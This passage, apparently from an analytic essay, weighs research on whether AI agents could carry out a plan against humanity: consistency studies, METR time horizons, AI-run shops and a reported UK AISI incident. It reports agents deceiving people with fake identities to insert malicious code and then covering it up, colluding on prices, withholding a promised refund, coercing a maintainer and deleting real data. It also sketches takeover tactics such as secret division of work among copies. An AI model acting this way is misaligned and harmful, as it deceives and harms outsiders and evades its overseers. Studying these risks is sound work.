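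A thousand copies of an AI can make a thousand attempts in the time one copy would need for one. But they would also fail a thousand times as fast, and if people caught one copy, they might shut down the rest. Karnofsky's enormous population of AIs would be most useful for attempts that leave no trace when they fail, such as searching for flaws in software that the AIs had copied onto their own machines.

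### How consistent are current agents?

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often agents can repeat a success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each one five times on every task in two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other has agents deal with airline customers, and the team used 26 of its tasks after excluding 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They scored the agents on twelve measures.

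To measure whether an agent got the same result each time, they calculated its share of successes $\hat{p}$ on each task and averaged $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If it succeeds in four runs out of five, the task scores only 0.36.

Agents were not very consistent by this measure, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Results varied even though the researchers had, where possible, turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's answers. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the assistant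 tasks, while accuracy improved much more.

Agents coped much better with broken tools. The researchers introduced faults such as time-outs and failed logins with 20% probability, and most models succeeded almost as often as without them. Many had more trouble when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

This is good evidence that agents can recover from errors that are easy to see. A time-out comes with a message, and the agent can usually try again or use another tool. But the team didn't test deliberate attacks, and people trying to stop an AI might let it believe that everything was going well. So we can learn little from these results about how an agent would recover from being deceived.

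Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be studied separately from capability, despite the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They accept that an agent that always succeeds must be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers will keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Two agents that each succeed 80% of the time can also differ in how predictably they fail. One may always fail on the same tasks, which its owner can then give to a person, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

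The objection seems strongest for tasks that have become routine. A model that can add up 2,176 numbers became reliable at arithmetic by getting better at it. An AI attempting a takeover would have to do many things for the first time, while people tried to stop it, so at least some steps would probably be near the limit of its ability. An agent is most likely to be inconsistent on those steps, succeeding on one attempt and failing on another.

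An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier for its owner to manage than one that fails at random. It may also be safer if it turns hostile, because it can't complete a plan that depends on one of those tasks, however often it tries. An agent that fails at random may eventually succeed, provided that its failures don't expose it first.

### Random failures and systematic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated which kind of failure dominates as models improve. They used a standard way of dividing up a model's errors:

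$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

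If an AI consistently pursued the wrong goal, its errors would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted result. The researchers asked whether future AIs would fail this way or like a disorganised person, whose mistakes don't further any goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and a family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

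The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this experiment doesn't settle the researchers' conclusion. One problem is that models reason longer about harder questions, so longer reasoning might not be what makes their errors more random. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing attempts at the same question. When attempts had more reasoning than usual, their errors were much more random than those in shorter attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

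Larger models' errors were not consistently more or less random than those of smaller models. In the family of open models, errors on easy questions became more systematic with size, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become more random, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (random error).

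In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues say that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They still worry about AIs that pursue a badly chosen goal because developers rewarded them for it.

Critics replied that the measure describes the mix of random and systematic error in a model, not how often the model errs. The discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* includes an imagined model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error is random, but it errs so rarely that it could carry out a long plan very well. One of the researchers answered that if such a model pursued an unwanted goal, it would at least not do so consistently across copies or over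 time. The team also agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that they had overstated some implications, and they revised their summary.

The critics seem right that these results offer little reassurance on their own. If a better model's squared bias fell from 6 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, the random share of its error would rise from 40% to 67%, even though its total error fell by more than two-thirds. The tests also measured how models fall short on assigned tasks, not how steadily a model would pursue a harmful plan if it had one. A model that makes random mistakes might still have quite consistent aims.

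Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again. But an AI with plenty of computing power could consult many copies of itself before it took an irreversible step. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote helped only slightly on the running-total task, so consulting copies might not work for every kind of task.

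## How long a task can AI agents finish, and where does their judgment fall short?

Nobody knows how many steps a plan against humanity would have, so a success rate per step is not enough to estimate the plan's chance of success. METR, the organisation whose data Ord used, measures tasks by how long they would take a person. In early 2025, the best agents had an even chance of completing a two-hour task. By November 2026, they had the same chance with a task of roughly a working week. Those tasks have a clear test of success, but agents do worse when somebody has to judge the quality of the work, and a takeover would include plenty of work like that.

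### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The easiest, such as spotting which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Getting a tool that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

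The researchers then timed skilled professionals on the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task's length is $\sqrt[3]{30 \times 60 \times 120} = 60$ minutes, while the ordinary average would be 70. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths.

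Each agent attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. To summarise an agent's record, the researchers fitted a curve, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail), and $\beta$ sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

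Suppose an agent succeeds in seven of eight attempts at a one-hour task, four of eight at an eight-hour task, and one of eight at a 64-hour task. A curve with $h = 8$ hours and $\beta = 1$ gives success rates of 89%, 50% and 11%, close to the actual 88%, 50% and 13%. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore about eight hours. Its 80% horizon is two hours, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. Among the agents Kwa and colleagues measured, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

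A plan that a single failure would ruin depends on what an agent can do almost every time, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 99% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What a horizon does not mean

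An eight-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can finish, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. Horizons also don't add up across separate jobs. A model that solves 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems has still only done one-hour tasks, since 1,000 people could have divided the problems among themselves. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

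A model may always succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail at others of similar length. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and found similar consistency. In 83% of cases, a model got the same result on every attempt at a task, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Agents look more consistent here than in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, perhaps because METR's tasks range from seconds to more than a day, so many are trivial or impossible for any given agent.

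An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. By that ratio, an agent with an eight-hour horizon might only finish tasks that would take an insider half an hour to an hour and a half.

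METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but were improving just as fast on both. In METR's later work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the finished product as a whole than when an automatic test scored it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

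By early 2025, AI agents were already improving at some of the abilities a long plan needs. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 failed because the agent made the crude error of repeating an action that hadn't worked. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had that cause, but half came from giving up too early. The two sets are not quite comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

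### A working week

By spring 2026, METR was running short of tasks that were hard enough. In May, when it published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, METR warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On 20 November, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.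 Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

A rough calculation supports the faster pace. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Doubling every 3.6 months would multiply that by ten in a year, to about 50 hours. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only about 16 hours.

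In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A one-month horizon is about two doublings from a 40-hour week. If the current pace continued, agents would reach it in the summer of 2027.

### Checks on the trend

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling in a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used results from 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human. They found that it hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both look like tenfold gains on METR's chart.

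The new method changes the estimates mainly for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, it nearly agrees with the old one, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and the results followed METR's figures almost exactly. So the chart seems to reflect real software skill, even if hours are an imperfect unit for it.

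Their warning about longer tasks matters more for plans that take months. The tasks they analysed take people at most about 30 hours, and difficulty may not rise in the same way beyond that. There might be another range where it rises little, so that an agent that could do a week's work could soon do a month's, or one where it rises sharply. The human times are also less certain than they appear on the chart, because METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

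ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026) examined how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

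An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the estimated doubling time, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the prediction of when agents will reach a given level by only a little over four months.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether the harder tasks went to more skilled people. If they did, the recorded times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. In that case, recent agents would be able to finish longer tasks than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

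### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting framework supplied Karnofsky's figures, now works at METR. On 14 January 2026 she predicted what the best agent's horizon on software tasks would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median forecast to 24 because progress might have sped up recently. She gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours.

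In February, METR estimated that the new Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. That was half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, which was still ten months away. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was persuaded by the work agents had completed. METR estimated that 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). Such projects would take one person weeks or months, though their instructions are unusually precise.

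By late November, models had reached a time horizon of one working week, which is at the top of the range she gave in January but less than half of her March guess. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in between and the year isn't over. Still, she is an expert who works with these measurements, and she seems to have guessed too low in January and perhaps too high seven weeks later. An agent's present horizon therefore offers limited reassurance, since forecasts can be wrong by that much and the horizon could grow tenfold within a year.

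### Work that nobody can score automatically

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress on tasks whose results can be checked. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this sort. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. On another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

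Neither result measures how far short the models fell. METR's staff design evaluations professionally and may have applied a strict standard, so a score of zero could include some near misses. Philosophers also often disagree about what makes an argument good. But the evaluation task is directly relevant to an AI trying to gain power by improving itself, since it would need good tests of its own weaknesses.

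Results are similar for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

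Agents seem to have about an even chance of finishing a week of work in METR's tests, but at OpenAI they seem to have that chance only on tasks that take about three hours. The gap may be partly because OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, while METR's scale uses newcomers' times. If newcomers would take 5 to 18 times as long, three hours would correspond to 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale, and the two results might agree fairly well. Agents would also succeed less often at OpenAI because real research is messier than METR's software tasks.

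The differences between types of work also suggest that how easily someone can check the result doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's agents did worst on code for serving a model, even though engineers can measure whether that code works quickly and correctly. Watching a training run may consist mostly of recognising familiar problems, although it seems to require experience. How much an agent must know about a company's own systems probably matters as well.

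The staff's choices affect these percentages too. As researchers learn what agents do well, they may assign them more of those tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. Or they may grow more ambitious and assign harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

### Will the shortfall last?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's results on open-ended work didn't surprise him, though he welcomed the attempt to measure such work.

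Epoch AI provides some support for their view. It found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all consisting mainly of programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers. It warns that progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

However, agents' judgment can improve even as it falls further behind their software skills. If those skills rise tenfold in a year and judgment doubles, the gap widens, but the agents' judgment is still twice as good as it was. Whether poor judgment would make a hostile AI fail depends on how good that judgment gets, not on how far it lags behind the AI's programming. The rise from 23% to 46% at OpenAI took seven months and happened in real research, so agents are clearly improving outside tests as well.

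The strongest evidence that the shortfall might close soon concerns AI research itself. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz summarizes the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development. According to that summary, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

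Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about what caused the acceleration. The published 1.9-fold figure comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Progress on such an index might therefore double in speed while judgment lags, if the benchmarks require little of it.

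Another inference from the report suggests that AI must be helping with more than easily checked work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. She was not involved in METR's assessment. Part of that progress comes from extra computing power, so better methods would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. In her simple model, the two matter equally:

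$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto L^{1/2}\,C^{1/2}.$$

If $C$ stays the same, the labour term has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, keeping up the faster pace takes more labour over time. Cotra guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and staff there have informally estimated twelvefold.

The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. At two-thirds, a three- to fivefold speed-up would be enough at the start, but at one-third, the researchers would need to work 8 to 27 times as fast. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

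But suppose a tenfold speedup is about right. If a researcher spends half the day on decisions that AI can't help with, AI can at most double the speed of their work, even if everything else is instant. To work ten times as fast, the researcher could spend no more than a tenth of their original time on such decisions. So AI research may need less human judgment than people think, or AI may already be supplying some of it. Or testing more ideas may make up for weaker judgment, since a team that can test 50 ideas in a week doesn't need to be so good at picking the best one. An AI with plenty of computing power could do the same, wherever it could test its ideas safely.

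In a smaller experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure. It shows that a few months of AI progress can speed up work when a person supplies the direction, but it didn't test what Fable 5 would have chosen to work on by itself.

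Nobody has shown that developers can train good judgment as efficiently as they train programming skills. But they have strong reasons to try, and increasingly capable AI to help them. It would therefore be risky to assume that the shortfall in judgment will last for years, even though faster progress on benchmarks is not yet proof that it is nearly over.

### Which parts of a hostile plan are verifiable?

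A plan against humanity would mix both kinds of work. The table sets some of its parts beside the closest evidence about current agents.

| Part of a hostile plan | How soon the AI would learn whether it had worked | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a flaw in software | Seconds to hours | METR's software tasks: about a working week |
| Keeping stolen servers and copies of itself running | Minutes to days | OpenAI's agents: 79% success at monitoring training runs, 25% at writing code to serve models |
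| Choosing the next experiment after a weapon fails | Weeks | LabBench: the best agents met about 41% of the criteria |
| Testing whether it had overcome a weakness | Only as soon as it could design a good test | METR's evaluation-design task: none useful |
| Comparing strategies for holding on to power | Years, or never | METR's philosophy task: worse than people |
| Recruiting helpers and keeping them loyal | Weeks, or never if a helper informs on it | None of these tests |

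The comparisons are rough, especially for strategy, since a shrewd politician can be a poor judge of philosophy. They also don't measure how well people would resist. But they suggest that an AI's progress would be very uneven, so it might hack into a company in an afternoon and then choose the wrong employee to bribe.

Such an AI might try to turn open-ended problems into verifiable ones. To persuade a guard to open a door, for example, it could test different stories on thousands of people online and use the one that worked best, instead of relying on its judgment to choose one. This is Christiano's trial and error, used deliberately. It works for problems that come up often and where failure has minor consequences. But an AI gets little practice at deciding when to stop cooperating and seize power, because it may have only one chance.

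An AI might also divide a long plan into shorter tasks. Cotra suspects that few projects are truly year-long tasks, and she thinks most large pieces of software consist of many jobs that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, with some acting as managers who assign the parts. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole project might itself take two months.

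Secrecy would help with dividing the work among copies, because a copy given only a small, innocent-looking part might do it without knowing what it was for. But secrecy would also make the parts harder to separate. If one copy lies to a supplier, another copy has to keep its story to the bank consistent with that lie, and if the bank asks an unexpected question, every copy dealing with the bank or the supplier needs to know the answer. Human companies handle this with meetings and shared files, but investigators could discover those if conspirators used them.

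## How do AI agents do when they act on their own in the real world?

Tests like METR's end within hours or days, and nobody haggles with the agent. In a shop, customers ask for favours, suppliers let the owner down and early mistakes cost money for weeks. Several groups have let agents run shops and other projects with little supervision. In a few cases, agents have also attacked real people without anyone asking them to.

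### From a loss to a profit

In 2024 the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, wanted to know whether an AI could keep a business going, which is harder than answering questions about running one. They built a simulation, described in *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), in which an agent managed a vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set its own prices.

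In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same task. But every model failed in some runs. Typically, an agent misjudged when a delivery would arrive or forgot an order, and then drew one wrong conclusion after another. In one run, Claude decided that its business had closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

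That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic wanted to see whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help, since its economic usefulness depends on that. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. According to Anthropic, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and for a while it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone pointed out that staff discounts made little sense in a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, Claudius agreed and said it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

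By the end of 2025 the shop was making a profit, and The Decoder reports that loss-making weeks had become rare. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given Claudius better tools, including one that showed what each item had cost. After watching the shop fail, people also wrote a checklist that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before promising anything to a customer. Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline, but this helped less. Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and on some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

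Scores in the simulation have risen too. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so these agents ran the business competently but missed most of the available profit. Opus 4.6 also saved money by promising a customer a refund and never sending it.

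In the summer of 2026, three models ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 made the most, with an average final balance of $11,182, though this isn't comparable with scores from the solo version. The agents could evidently conspire without help from people, but their agreement didn't last.

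AI agents that run real shops still depend on people for physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where agents decided what to stock and how much to charge. Andon Labs would restock a machine if its agent paid a fee. The company has since let agents run cafes, stores and radio stations.

### Open-ended goals in public

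The agents in AI Village have had less structure than a shopkeeper has. In the spring of 2025, AI Digest asked the first four agents to choose a charity and raise money for it. They raised about $2,000 in a month, with advice from people watching online. Later that year, agents designed a psychology experiment and did the laborious work of recruiting 39 participants, but they left out the experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare.

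That December, AI Digest asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, one of them emailed an unsolicited thank-you note to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, who responded furiously in public. AI Digest then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails.

These projects offer some evidence about whether agents can recruit human helpers, which METR's tests and the office-work tests didn't cover. Agents persuaded strangers to donate, fill in a survey and come to a party. But those people could see it was an AI experiment, and many probably took part out of curiosity. A hostile AI would also need people's help for much longer than these tasks took.

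### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. Their colleagues were testing how well agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To find out what the agents could do at their best, they had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks.

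UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to slip the code in again. It continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

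The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of resulting harm. But it says the agent came close to succeeding in several cases, because vigilant people, rather than a technical barrier, stopped it.

The institute accepts part of the blame. In some runs, its instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

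During the attack, Mythos 5 kept to one aim through many setbacks and changed its story when people challenged it. But the project it chose had no connection with the test, so even if the maintainer had accepted the code, Mythos 5 would probably have been no closer to the data it was looking for.

### Did it know they were real?

Mythos 5 had called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this belief mattered. The researchers took the summary of past work that the model relied on and cut it off just before the attack. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

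With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When a section headed "do not attack" was also added, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. For example, it concluded that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. They found 15 types of bad argument like this, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so the mistakes don't seem to come from a lack of ability.

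Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum, the model was less likely to attack if it recognised the possible harm early, but it almost never stopped an attack once it had begun.

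Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate incident. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence the model had seen, one piece at a time and without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Like the taxi model with its accurate map, Mythos 5 could apparently draw the right conclusion, but did so less often in the middle of a job.

### Restraint or obstacles

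The institute's researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common this behaviour was. Each scenario began partway through a cybersecurity challenge, after earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
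|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wasn't able to. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might therefore have attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its successors.

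Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected their behaviour was being tested. They raised that suspicion much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tools were returning made-up results.

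Low rates in one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. Anthropic re-created the separate incident using a challenge with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is lower but still far above their rates of 1% and 0.3% in the institute's scenarios. These two newer models took harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows what they would have done to a real target.

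### Three kinds of mishap

When an agent does damage, it may have lacked an ability, misunderstood its instructions or pursued an aim nobody wanted. An example of the first is from July 2025, when a product manager asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent didn't check and started moving the files. Each one overwrote the last, and nearly all were lost. The agent failed at error recovery, since looking at the folder would have revealed the problem.

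Claude Opus 4.7 misread its instructions during a cybersecurity exercise. It found a real company with the same name as the fictional target and recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It did this in all four runs that Anthropic found. When Anthropic replayed the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Better instructions might therefore prevent this kind of mistake, but they wouldn't have got Gemini CLI into the habit of checking.

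In early 2026, an autonomous agent seems to have pursued an unwanted aim after a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected its code. The agent published an article attacking him personally, which Anthropic describes as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. As far as is publicly known, nobody told the agent to attack anyone, but owners of this type of agent can write a description of its character, and such a description may have encouraged the attack.

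Mythos 5's conduct in July doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. It worked toward what the testers had asked for, but used means they would never have approved. Anthropic calls this recklessness. In the incidents from its own tests, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

Serious cases also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found only four incidents of this severity, all in cybersecurity exercises. But most of those records probably came from settings where the model had no access to outsiders, so the search is weak evidence of how often agents would cause harm if they had the opportunity.

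### Do more agents make up for weak ones?

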